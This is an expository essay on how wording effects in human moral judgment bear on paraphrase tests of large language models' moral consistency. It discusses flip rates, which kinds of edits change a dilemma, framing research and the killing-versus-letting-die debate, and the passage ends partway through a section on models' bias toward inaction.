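# Wording effects on human moral judgment and the design of paraphrase tests for AI

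## What a paraphrase test of moral judgment assumes

A moral dilemma is a situation in which every available choice sacrifices something that matters, such as a life or a promise. Psychologists have long presented dilemmas to people as short written stories that end with a question. They have found wording effects, meaning that the way a case is described or the question is phrased can change people's verdicts.

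Researchers now test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with the same sort of story because many people ask these systems for moral advice. In one common check, the paraphrase test, a researcher gives a model one dilemma in several wordings and looks at whether its verdict, meaning its answer about what is right or what somebody should do, stays the same. If the verdict changes, the researcher counts that as inconsistency. This is justified only if the rewording didn't change the dilemma itself, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

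### Why researchers test for consistency

Here is a dilemma of the usual kind:

"A flood will drown five people in a tunnel. Mara, the engineer, can open a gate that sends the water into a side tunnel, where one person will drown. Should she open it?"

People disagree about Mara, and there is no established correct answer. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), an early paraphrase test, gives this lack of agreed answers as its reason for measuring consistency.

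Moral judgments can be checked for consistency without an answer key. The philosopher Demaree-Cotton explains why in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014). Anyone who holds both a belief and its denial has at least one false belief, even if we don't know which. A verdict on one case also commits a person to the same verdict on every case that has no morally relevant difference from it. In her example, someone who thinks it wrong to divert a runaway trolley must think it just as wrong when the storyteller has a Scottish accent. She considers wording as irrelevant as accent.

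The computer scientists Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned the same idea into a general method for AI systems whose answers nobody can mark. They write the rule as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here the x's are inputs and f(x) is the model's answer to x. P is a relation between the inputs, and Q is the relation that the correct answers must then have. In a paraphrase test, P is "these texts describe the same case" and Q is "the verdicts agree". If P holds and Q fails, at least one verdict is wrong, though the test cannot show which. If P fails, the test shows nothing about whether the verdicts are correct. The test therefore depends on P, which a researcher has to judge by reading the texts.

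One can object that this assumes there is a right answer about Mara. Fluri and colleagues do assume one, because in their set-up the truth exists and people merely lack access to it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, regard correctness in moral judgment as undefined but still think instability matters, partly because the outcome may then depend on how skillfully people present their problems. That seems right to the extent that the problems really are the same, since even a person who doubts that there are moral truths can object to advice that depends on prose style.

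### The test, step by step

The researcher starts with a written dilemma and rewrites it. A rewrite of Mara's case might read: "Five people in a tunnel are going to drown in a flood. Mara, the engineer, is able to open a gate and send the water into a side tunnel, and one person there will drown. Should she open the gate?" Large studies usually use another language model to write the paraphrases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produce the altered versions. Two people then checked a sample of 100. The study did not include Gemini among the four models it tested, because a model may respond to traces of its own style.

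Next, the researcher puts each wording to the model in a fresh session, so that the model has no record of the other wordings. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran every scenario in isolation for this reason. A model that can see its earlier answer can repeat it. Comparison alone can also change a verdict, at least in people. *Moral preference reversals*, a set of six studies with 719 participants, asked about killing one person directly to save many and killing one person indirectly to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the two acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged them side by side.

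The last step is to compare the answers. The researcher usually asks for a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no, and compares only that. Comparing whole replies would exaggerate the inconsistency. For example, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found that irrelevant additions to a prompt often changed how many moral considerations a model listed, while the considerations stayed much the same.

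The usual summary is the flip rate, the share of compared pairs of answers in which the verdict differs. Suppose a model answers yes to three wordings of Mara's case and no to a fourth. The four answers make six pairs, three of which differ, so the flip rate is 50%. A researcher who compares each rewrite only with the original would instead get 33% if the no came from a rewrite, or 100% if it came from the original. Flip rates from two studies therefore can't be compared without knowing which pairs each study counted. Models also sometimes change their answer to an identical text, so a study needs to report the flip rate for exact repeats as a noise floor.

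Two recent papers found little evidence that rewording changes models' moral judgments. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave ten pairs of paraphrases to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 prompts, such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolor from the rain first, and detected no reliable shift in four models after rewording.

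van Nuenen and Sachdeva got two quite different numbers from one set of models and dilemmas. Small surface edits, such as a changed detail about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is largely within the noise floor of 4% to 13%. Retelling the post from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Which of these figures measures the models' inconsistency depends on whether the retold post still presents the same case.

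### Two ways to get the wrong result

A tester can wrongly fault a model for responding to a real change in the story. Suppose a rewrite of the flood story calls Mara "a passer-by" when the original made her the engineer, who may have duties at that gate that a passer-by lacks. Or suppose the rewrite says one person "may drown" in the side tunnel, where the original said "will drown". A model that answers no to the original and yes to the rewrite has not contradicted itself. Fluri and colleagues checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand, but still warn that some might plausibly describe different events.

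Sauter and Schirmer made such edits on purpose, and their results show how much the edits can move a model. They altered one feature of dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, for instance by replacing anonymous hostages with "your family". Across 22 models, most of the shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, toward breaking the rule. A survey of 132 people found shifts in the same direction. If a paraphrase set accidentally included edits like these, the tester would record the shifts as inconsistency.

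Borderline edits are harder to catch. One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's alterations adds that the other person in the quarrel has "done this kind of thing before". They class it as a persuasion cue, meaning rhetoric that leaves the moral conflict unchanged. But a history of bad behavior is also evidence, and many fair-minded readers would give it some weight. Both of their checkers agreed that all 100 sampled rewrites kept the core conflict, but a rewrite can do that and still add a relevant fact. A similar doubt applies to *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), which reports moral inconsistency across "minimally varied but contextually similar" scenarios, because how far that counts against the models depends on what varied.

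The opposite mistake is to pass a model that ignores real changes. A model that answers no to every question has a flip rate of zero, and real models can come close to this. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. With the two outcomes labeled "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. A tester who reworded the stories but kept the labels would probably have concluded that the model's judgments were stable.

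A milder bias of this kind appears in stronger models. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that the models they tested, apart from GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, regardless of which action "no" meant. If every wording of the flood story ends with "Should she open it?", that tendency pushes every answer toward "no" and makes the flip rate lower than it should be.

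Training can also make a model more consistent without improving its judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to argue about dilemmas, rewarding it for arguments that the model itself preferred. Reversing the order of the two options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts on hard cases before training and 6.6% afterward, but its accuracy in matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Showing the untrained model four worked examples reduced the flips even more, to 2.1%, but the model then called 32 of 587 easy cases irresolvable, up from five. These results concern option order, and rewording might have different effects.

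Avoiding one of these mistakes makes the other more likely. A tester who changes only commas will almost never alter the case, but will learn little when the model passes. One partial remedy is to include versions in which the verdict ought to change, or at least ought not to change in a certain direction. Fluri and colleagues did this with bail decisions by making a suspect's criminal record worse and looking for cases where GPT-3.5-turbo's decision changed from refusing bail to granting it. They found 78 among 1,560 suspects. For Mara, the tester could put one person in the main tunnel and five in the side tunnel. If the model's answer is still to open the gate, the tester has found a problem that no paraphrase would have exposed.

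### Human experiments as a warning list

Paraphrase writers need to know which edits are risky, and intuition is a poor guide because risky edits often look harmless. Experiments on people help identify them. Demaree-Cotton describes the standard example, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen and pulling a lever would send it onto a side track with one. People are more likely to approve of pulling the lever when they read about saving the five than when they read about killing the one, even though they know in both cases that five will live and one will die.

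A finding like this is a reason to be wary of an edit, but it does not settle whether the edit changed the case. People may have noticed something that deserved weight, or the wording may have biased them. Either way, swapping "save" for "kill" is a bad idea in an ordinary paraphrase. If people noticed something that deserved weight, a changed verdict may be the correct response, but if they were biased, the tester is measuring that particular bias and should report it as such.

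Experiments on wording effects can show each person one wording and compare groups (a between-subjects design) or show each person all the wordings (a within-subjects design). A between-subjects design stops people from noticing the manipulation, but the researcher sees only the difference between groups. Demaree-Cotton gives an invented example in which 90% of people approve of an act under one wording and 20% under another, and concludes that 70% would have answered differently under the other wording. That figure is the minimum, since it assumes that nobody would move against the trend. The true share could be as high as 90%, if 80% of people would go from yes to no and 10% from no to yes. If 60% approve under both wordings, the groups do not differ, but up to 80% of people might still have answered differently under the other wording.

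*Moral framing effects within subjects*, by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, argues that between-subjects designs alone cannot accurately estimate how far framing moves moral judgment, and it tests four kinds of framing within subjects instead. The drawback of a within-subjects design is that some participants may recall their earlier answers. This can happen even when researchers leave a gap, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), where people judged the same dilemmas three times at intervals of six to eight days. A model in a fresh session cannot recall its earlier answers, so the paraphrase test is in effect a within-subjects experiment on a subject with no memory. A model's flip rate is therefore not the same quantity as a difference between two groups of people.

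Many human studies collect ratings, say from 1 for "forbidden" to 7 for "required", and report Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If two wordings produce averages of 4.0 and 4.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d is 0.5. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the customary labels (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large) and warns that they are arbitrary. He also describes a more intuitive measure, the chance that a random person from the higher group gives a higher rating than a random person from the lower one. For a d of 0.5 that chance is about 64%, where 50% would mean no effect. A shift of half a standard deviation moves many people from no to yes near the middle of the scale but may move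 almost nobody near either end, so there is no fixed conversion from d to flips.

Models aren't necessarily sensitive to the same changes as people. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, people's judgments shifted most when the story involved someone close to them, by about 12 percentage points, and least when the text spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, by about 8. Most of the models shifted most when the text spelled out the benefits. So a list of edits that shift human judgments may include some that don't change a given model's verdicts, and a tester who relies on it would then reject a few usable paraphrases.

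A list that is too short does more harm. Oh and Demberg cite survey research in which typos and scrambled letters, which are known to have little effect on people, changed language models' answers. In their own experiment, changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed nearly all of LLaMa2-7B-chat's apparent preferences about whom the car should spare. Newer models may well be less sensitive to labels, but no list drawn from human experiments would have included this effect. If a tester lets the layout change along with the sentences, either change could cause a reversal.

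## When two descriptions present the same case

A changed verdict shows inconsistency only if both texts present the same case, but "the same case" can mean several things. A tester might require any of the following:

- the same final outcome, so that the same people live and die
- the same truth conditions, so that any state of the world that makes one text true also makes the other true
- the same information for a reasonable reader, including whatever the reader can infer
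- the same morally relevant facts, meaning all the facts that should affect the verdict

Roughly speaking, the requirements get stricter as the list goes on.

Two descriptions can share an outcome and still have different truth conditions. "Mara opened the gate, and the man in the side tunnel drowned" and "Mara left the gate open, and the man in the side tunnel drowned" end with the same death, but the first can be true only if the gate was shut beforehand.

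"The gate holds in 80% of floods" and "The gate fails in 20% of floods" have the same truth conditions, provided that a gate either holds or fails. They may still give a reader different information, because someone who reads about failures may suspect that this gate is worse than most.

Pairs that give readers the same information but differ in a morally relevant fact are harder to find, but they can occur when readers lack some background knowledge. Suppose one version calls Mara "the shift engineer" and another calls her "the site engineer", and that in this line of work only the shift engineer is responsible for the gate. Most readers would learn from either title only that she is an engineer who works there, but the titles imply different duties to the people in the tunnels. A model trained on engineering manuals might respond to that difference even when a human checker had missed it.

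The engineer example also shows that two descriptions can meet one requirement and fail another, since the two versions differ in truth conditions even though most readers learn the same from both. Similarly, moving the flood from Tuesday to Wednesday changes the truth conditions but, in an ordinary story, no morally relevant fact. Truth conditions depend only on the sentences and the world, whereas the information a reader gains also depends on what the reader already knows, and only some facts are morally relevant.

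### What a choice of words gives away

Psychologists long treated two sentences as interchangeable if they were logically equivalent, meaning that each is true whenever the other is, and considered it irrational to respond to them differently. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, proposed a stricter standard, information equivalence, which two descriptions meet only if a listener can't learn anything relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

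Speakers rarely choose at random. Let "A" and "B" be two logically equivalent descriptions and C some background fact that the listener is unsure about. Sher and McKenzie point out that if

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

so that speakers are more likely to say "A" when C holds, then it follows from Bayes' theorem that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

Suppose half of all floodgates are worse than average, and engineers quote the failure rate for 60% of the worse gates but only 20% of the better ones, and the success rate for the rest. Someone who hears a failure rate should then think it 75% likely that the gate is one of the worse ones, compared with 33% for someone who hears the equivalent success rate.

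To see whether people choose their words this way, Sher and McKenzie had participants roll a six-sided die six times and describe the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had the opposite. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, so black could come up often even on a mostly white die. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the participants with a mostly white die reported how many rolls came up black, but only 36% of those with a mostly black die did. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than they would have expected.

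Listeners seem to pick up on this. In another experiment, participants had a full glass and an empty one, poured water from one to the other, and were then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They handed over the glass that had started out full more often when asked for a half-empty cup. Follow-up questions showed that they hadn't guessed the purpose of the experiment. McKenzie and Nelson had already found the pattern in both speakers and listeners in 2003, using written questionnaires about cups and medical treatments.

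Wording can also reveal an opinion. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team to a supervisor. Those who had read that the team was brilliant were much more likely to quote its success rate than those who had read that it was incompetent, though the rate was the same. Similarly, a reader of a moral story may take the narrator's choice of words as a hint about who behaved well.

In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wordings at random, so they reveal nothing, as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. But participants usually see one wording and don't know it was chosen at random, and a model that receives a single paraphrase in a fresh session is in the same position. A tester can reduce the problem by supplying the background fact. If the story mentions that most gates fail in 20% of floods,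 a reader can infer little more from the engineer's choice of words about how this gate compares.

People disagree about whether they should respond to such hints. McKenzie and colleagues described a doctor who could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. They included a pie chart to make the equivalence obvious. Just over half of the participants thought it was in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her. Reading arguments for or against this made no significant difference.

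### Do wording effects discredit moral intuitions?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about human judgment. Moral intuitionism is the view that we can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from other beliefs. In 2008 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued against it using framing effects, a term that for him covers both the wording of cases and the order in which people read them. Demaree-Cotton quotes his argument, which goes roughly like this:

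1. If the conditions in which we form a moral intuition make it unreliable, and we ought to know this, then the intuition needs support from other beliefs.
2. Wherever framing affects an intuition, the intuition is unreliable.
3. Framing affects our moral intuitions in many situations.
4. We ought to be aware of this.
5. So in all those situations, our moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

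Demaree-Cotton accepts that unreliable intuitions need support, but she thinks a framing effect makes an intuition unreliable only if the effect is likely enough to decide the verdict. She puts that chance at about one in five in the experiments she surveys.

Demaree-Cotton also doubts that some of the supposedly equivalent descriptions are equivalent. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich tested a story in which shooting one captive would save the others. Among people who weren't philosophers, 19% thought there was an obligation to shoot when the person with the gun was "you", and 53% when it was "Jim". Philosophers went the other way, with 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". Sinnott-Armstrong considers it morally irrelevant who has the gun. Demaree-Cotton replies that readers know a great deal about themselves that they don't know about Jim, such as their motives, how the act would affect them afterward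 and whether they could go through with it. Her reply seems right, but it doesn't explain why the wording affected the two groups in opposite ways.

Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors respond briefly to this kind of objection in a later meta-analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021). They note that critics dispute whether particular descriptions convey the same information, but maintain that if people judge truly equivalent descriptions differently, their judgments are still unreliable. This is true, but someone has to show that the descriptions are equivalent. The meta-analysis requires the options to be "equivalent in all morally relevant respects" and leaves out experiments that changed the facts, such as the number of workers on a track. Yet the check it describes is that both versions have the same expected value, meaning the average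 outcome weighted by probability. Killing one person and letting one person die have the same expected value, so this check alone can't establish moral equivalence.

According to McKenzie and colleagues, critics must show not only that a wording leaks information, but also that whatever leads speakers to choose it justifies the way listeners respond. They concede that nobody has established this for choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, which is the design of the most famous framing experiment. Invented dilemmas may also leave less to infer. A doctor's wording can be evidence about a real treatment, but when an experimenter writes that pulling a lever will save five people and kill one, readers learn nothing more about the lever from the word "kill". At most, they can infer what the writer thinks of pulling it. Most of the experiments in Demaree-Cotton's survey changed only the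 order of the cases and left each description the same.

McKenzie and colleagues also offer a defense that doesn't involve leaked information, which is that a person's values may not rank two options. They mention Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. Being torn is different from finding two options exactly equal, because any small improvement to one of two equal options would settle the matter. Someone who is torn about Mara's gate may still be torn after learning that there are six people in the main tunnel, not five. If that person would open the gate under one wording and leave it shut under another, neither choice is necessarily a mistake.

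This defense works better for choices than for moral claims. It may be acceptable to say "I would open it" on one occasion and "I would leave it shut" on another, but "opening it is wrong" and "opening it is not wrong" can't both be true of the same case. So if moral claims can be true at all, Sinnott-Armstrong is right that contradictory verdicts on truly equivalent descriptions contain an error. His broader conclusion depends on how many of the published effects involve such contradictions and how often they decide a verdict, and neither side has settled that.

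### Two prompts for 82 models

AI researchers can run into the same difficulty. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two descriptions of a life-or-death vote between options A and B. Their "instrumental" version states that people who choose A will survive, and that people who choose B will die if less than 50% choose B. Their "cooperative" version states that people who choose B will die if more than 50% choose A, and that everyone will survive if more than 50% choose B.

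Each model answered each prompt 20 times, each time in a new session. The models chose option B in 70 of 1,640 answers to the instrumental prompt (4.3%) and 1,128 of 1,640 answers to the cooperative one (68.8%). The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models barely changed. Wang and Zhang regard the two prompts as logically equivalent, so they conclude that wording can overwhelm logic.

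They support that with a table of who lives and who dies under each result. Their table is consistent, but some of its entries don't come from the prompts. This is what a reader can find in the prompts themselves:

| Who, and under what result | Instrumental prompt | Cooperative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A-voters, if most people choose A | survive | no information |
| B-voters, if most people choose A | die | die |
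| A-voters, if most people choose B | survive | survive |
| B-voters, if most people choose B | no information | survive |
| A-voters, in an exact tie | survive | no information |
| B-voters, in an exact tie | no information | no information |

Most readers would probably fill the gaps as Wang and Zhang did, which makes the outcomes match. But the two prompts still have different truth conditions, because if a majority for A killed every voter, the cooperative prompt would be accurate and the instrumental prompt would be false.

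The instrumental prompt also omits the best reason to choose B, which is that a majority for B saves everyone, and the cooperative prompt omits the best reason to choose A, which is that A is safe whatever the others do. A model that picks A after the instrumental prompt and B after the cooperative one may be responding sensibly to what it was given. At best, the two prompts share a final outcome, and only once the reader has supplied the missing information.

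Some of the 64.5 percentage point gap may still be a wording effect. Wang and Zhang also sorted the answers by whether the model had produced visible reasoning first. On the cooperative prompt, B received 81.1% of the answers without reasoning and 25.4% of those with it. On the instrumental prompt, the figures were 5.4% and 0.3%, so the gap between the prompts was about 76 points without reasoning and 25 points with it. Perhaps the models that reasoned worked out that A was safe. But the two groups of answers may have come from different models, so reasoning isn't the only explanation.

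A fairer pair would state every outcome in both versions. One could read: "Everyone who chooses A survives. Those who choose B survive if at least half of all voters choose B, and die otherwise." The other could read: "If at least half of all voters choose B, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who chose A survive." The two versions have the same truth conditions and differ mainly in which fact comes first and whether the reader thinks about individuals or the group. If models still switched from A to B, Wang and Zhang's conclusion would be much more convincing.

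### Three classes of edit

Requiring two descriptions to have the same outcome is too weak a standard for a paraphrase test. Requiring the same truth conditions would reject an edit that only changes an irrelevant weekday, yet accept one that changes what the description hints at. It is more useful to ask whether an edit changes a relevant fact and, if it doesn't, whether it changes a cue.

A case-changing edit alters, adds or removes a fact that could bear on the verdict. Wang and Zhang's prompts differ in this way, and so do two versions of a quarrel if only one includes the other person's past bad behavior. A changed verdict after such an edit is not evidence of inconsistency.

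A cue-changing edit keeps the stated facts but shifts the emphasis, the tone or what a reader is likely to infer. Examples include replacing "holds in 80% of floods" with "fails in 20% of floods" and the fairer pair of voting prompts. If the verdict changes, the model is sensitive to that cue. This sensitivity is a fault unless the cue gave the model a good reason to answer differently.

A neutral edit changes neither the facts nor any cue known to affect verdicts, as when "Mara can open the gate" becomes "Mara is able to open the gate". If the verdict changes after such an edit, that counts as inconsistency, once the tester has allowed for how much verdicts vary when the wording stays the same. The label "neutral" is provisional, because a later experiment may find that the edit does affect the verdicts of people or models.

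McKenzie and colleagues describe a test by the linguist Bart Geurts that can help spot some cue-changing edits. The tester puts "It's good that" in front of both sentences. "It's good that the gate holds in 80% of floods" sounds normal, but "It's good that the gate fails in 20% of floods" sounds as if the speaker wants the gate to fail. The test only catches shifts between positive and negative descriptions, and McKenzie and colleagues doubt that a difference in meaning matters if the information is the same.

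Cues can also imply facts. "Mara finally opened the gate" describes the same event as "Mara opened the gate", but most readers will infer that she delayed, and the delay could make her blameworthy. When an inference is that strong and relevant, it is safer to class the edit as case-changing.

A harder problem is that people with different moral theories disagree about which facts are relevant. A strict consequentialist judges acts only by their consequences. If the same man drowns and everything else turns out the same, it makes no difference to her whether Mara opened the gate or left it open. Someone who accepts the doing-allowing distinction thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so he sees two different cases. The consequentialist may care whether the man had one year left to live or forty, while someone who thinks everybody has an equal claim to rescue may not.

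Expert opinion doesn't settle which of them is right. In a study included in Demaree-Cotton's survey, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people whether it is morally worse to save others by actively killing one person than by allowing one to die. Between 44% and 59% agreed in every group, from people outside academia to philosophers, as did 56% of those with a doctorate in ethics.

A tester who doesn't know a model's moral outlook should therefore treat an edit as changing the case if the altered fact matters on any moral view that informed people seriously defend. This rule excludes some pairs that a consequentialist would accept, but the tester can still use them if the model has committed to a theory. For example, a model that professes strict consequentialism contradicts itself if it condemns Mara for opening the gate but not for leaving it open, when the consequences are the same.

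## Killing, letting die and saving

A paraphrase that uses "kill", "save" or "let die" may do one of three things. It may describe the same act differently, so that Mara's opening the gate becomes "killing one person" or "saving five". It may change the act, so that Mara lets somebody drown instead of killing them. Or it may label an event that reasonable people classify differently, as when a doctor switches off a ventilator and the patient dies. Researchers often call all three framing, but a changed verdict means something different in each case.

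### One act, described as killing or as saving

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, ran the experiment behind the standard trolley example. They gave people hypothetical dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half of the participants read a "Kill" wording and half read a "Save" wording, with identical outcomes, and the wording strongly influenced how they resolved the dilemmas. A second experiment tested the effect of the order of the dilemmas. Petrinovich and O'Neill caution that, across both experiments, the effects were not always large and did not always appear.

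Demaree-Cotton leaves this experiment out of her calculations because its participants chose what to do rather than judging whether an act was right. Someone might say "I would pull the lever" and still think it wrong. She also suspects that questions about decisions produce larger framing effects than questions about moral beliefs. If so, the experiment may overstate how much the words "kill" and "save" change moral judgments. Because the two kinds of question differ, a tester shouldn't ask "What would you do?" after one paraphrase and "Is it permissible?" after another.

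For Mara, the two wordings might be:

- "Mara can open the gate. This will kill the one person in the side tunnel, while the five in the main tunnel live."
- "Mara can open the gate. This will save the five people in the main tunnel, while the one in the side tunnel dies."

Both versions include what Mara can do, who would live and who would die, so this is a cue-changing edit. It is related to gain-loss framing, the subject of the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues, but "kill" also presents Mara as the cause of the loss. An agentless description would leave her out.

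The edit changes the case if the writer omits the outcome of one option. A reader who learns that the flood threatens five people, and that opening the gate will kill one, may wonder whether the five would drown anyway. "Save" can also mislead because it applies to both options, since leaving the gate shut saves the person in the side tunnel. A tester who wants a plain baseline can avoid both "kill" and "save" and write, "If she opens the gate, one person will drown. If she leaves it shut, five will."

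### Killing and letting die

Now suppose the gate starts out open:

"A flood is pouring through an open gate into a side tunnel, where one person will drown. Mara, the engineer, can close the gate, but the water will then fill the main tunnel, where five people will drown. Should she close it?"

As in the original story, either one person or five people will die. But now the one person will die and the five will live if Mara does nothing. Whether this change matters morally depends on whether doing harm is morally different from allowing it, which philosophers call the doing-allowing distinction.

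Philippa Foot defended the distinction in her 1984 essay *Killing and Letting Die* with two rescue cases. In one, we are driving to save five people from drowning and have no time to stop for one person who also needs help. In the other, somebody lies trapped on the road, and we can reach the five only by driving over him. Foot thought that we may drive on in the first case but not in the second, though in both cases driving on would save five people and one would die. On her account, people who kill start a fatal sequence of events or keep one going, while people who let someone die allow a sequence already under way to run its course. She held that our duty not to harm people is generally stronger than our duty to help them.

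James Rachels attacked the distinction between killing and letting die in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), using a pair of cases. Smith stands to inherit money if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches, ready to push him back under. Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith. Since the only difference is that Smith killed his cousin and Jones let his die, he concluded that this difference doesn't matter in itself.

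Rachels was in effect running a paraphrase test, but his inference has a gap. Shelly Kagan, who also rejects the distinction between killing and letting die, pointed out in 1988 that a factor can matter in some cases without mattering in all of them. Perhaps Jones's malice and the ease of the rescue make him as blameworthy as if he had caused the death. Foot's drivers have no malice, and in their cases the distinction seems to matter a great deal.

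Fiona Woollard, a more recent defender of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, tries to explain why it should matter in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015). She argues that our bodies and possessions truly belong to us only if other people generally may not impose on them. This protects us from harm that others would do. Our bodies and possessions also wouldn't truly belong to us if we always had to use them for others' benefit, so we may sometimes allow harm that we could prevent. Consequentialists can reply that the five people in the tunnel also have bodies, and that we should protect as many bodies as we can.

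Psychologists call the tendency to judge harmful acts as worse than equally harmful omissions "omission bias". The word "bias" implies a mistake, but on Foot's or Woollard's view the tendency is often correct. There is fairly strong evidence that people have it. In a classic 1991 experiment, Spranca, Minsk and Baron showed each participant both the harmful act and the harmful omission. Critics doubted that the effect would survive if people saw only one of them. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested this with 313 American participants in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, after publicly registering their plan.

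In one story, a tennis player called John knows that his opponent, Ivan, is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. Either John recommends the dressing, or Ivan orders it himself while John says nothing. In the other, Ellen is the only witness to a car accident and wants to protect the guilty driver, Lyle. She either tells the police that the innocent driver caused it or keeps quiet. Participants rated how immoral the behavior was and how much compensation the victim should receive.

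| Measure | Tennis story (Cohen's d) | Accident story (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Immorality | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Compensation | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Perceived intention to cause the effect | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Perceived understanding of the effect | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Ratings were higher for the act in all of these comparisons. For immorality, if one person who read about the act and one who read about the omission were picked at random, the first would give the harsher rating about 63% of the time.

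The last two rows complicate the result. People who read about the act were also more likely to think that John or Ellen intended the harm and understood what would happen, which may partly explain their judgments. Jamison and colleagues discuss this role of intention, which the original experiment had tried to hold constant by showing people all the versions. In the accident story, Ellen also lies to the police in one version and stays silent in the other, and lying to the police is wrong for reasons that have little to do with acts and omissions. The experiment shows that readers judge the two versions differently, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from doing versus allowing.

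Professional philosophers show the pattern too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that just over half of people with a doctorate in ethics accept the general principle. They also asked this group to compare particular cases of taking a person's oxygen or vest with cases of not giving it. According to figures Demaree-Cotton collected, between 62% and 83% judged the act and the omission morally different, depending on the item and the order of the cases.

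Changing Mara's story so that the gate is already open is a case-changing edit, because it alters a fact that many informed people think matters.

### When people disagree about whether it was killing

People can agree about what happened and still disagree about whether it was a killing. If a doctor switches off a ventilator because the patient asked her to, many people would say that she let him die of his illness. If the patient's greedy nephew sneaks in and switches it off, most would say that the nephew killed him. The physical act is the same, but the nephew isn't providing the treatment and has no permission to end it.

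In *Intention, Temporal Order, and Moral Judgments* (2008), Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues studied how people judge acts that have both a good and a bad effect. The order in which the two effects occurred changed whether people classified the act as killing, while the agent's intentions changed whether they judged it wrong. The researchers took this as evidence that people don't base their judgment of whether an act is wrong on whether they classify it as killing.

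This is a problem for a tester who wants to use the word "kill" to check whether two versions present the same case. Readers might call the act killing in only one version and still judge both acts alike. They might also call both acts killing but have good reason to judge them differently, because the agents' intentions differed.

The finding about temporal order suggests that a paraphrase writer who moves a clause may unintentionally change the story, because readers often assume that events happened in the order they are described. "The man drowned and the main tunnel drained" and "The main tunnel drained and the man drowned" may suggest different sequences. In the first, the man's death could even seem to be part of how the five survived. If the sequence matters to the story, the writer should state it with "before" or "after" in every version.

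Mara's story can include a disputed killing too:

"Mara is holding a broken gate shut by hand. This keeps the flood out of a side tunnel, where one person is working, but sends it toward five people in the main tunnel. She lets go. The five survive, and the one person drowns."

When Mara lets go of the gate, she could be described as killing the man or as no longer protecting him. Adding "She killed him" to one version and "She let him drown" to another is a cue-changing edit, since the reader already knows what she did and the label mainly conveys the writer's opinion. Replacing the description with the label is worse, because it changes the case. A reader who learns only that Mara killed a man to save five will probably imagine something quite unlike letting go of a gate. The safest wording keeps the physical description and omits the label.

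### Models that prefer to do nothing

Language models also seem to favor inaction, sometimes more than people do. The main evidence comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), the published version of the paper cited earlier for its finding about "no" answers. Its first study compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some prompts asked the models to decide as a person would, and others asked for advice.

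*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. The other 13 set the costs and benefits of an action against a moral rule, and included cases about assisted suicide and whistleblowing.

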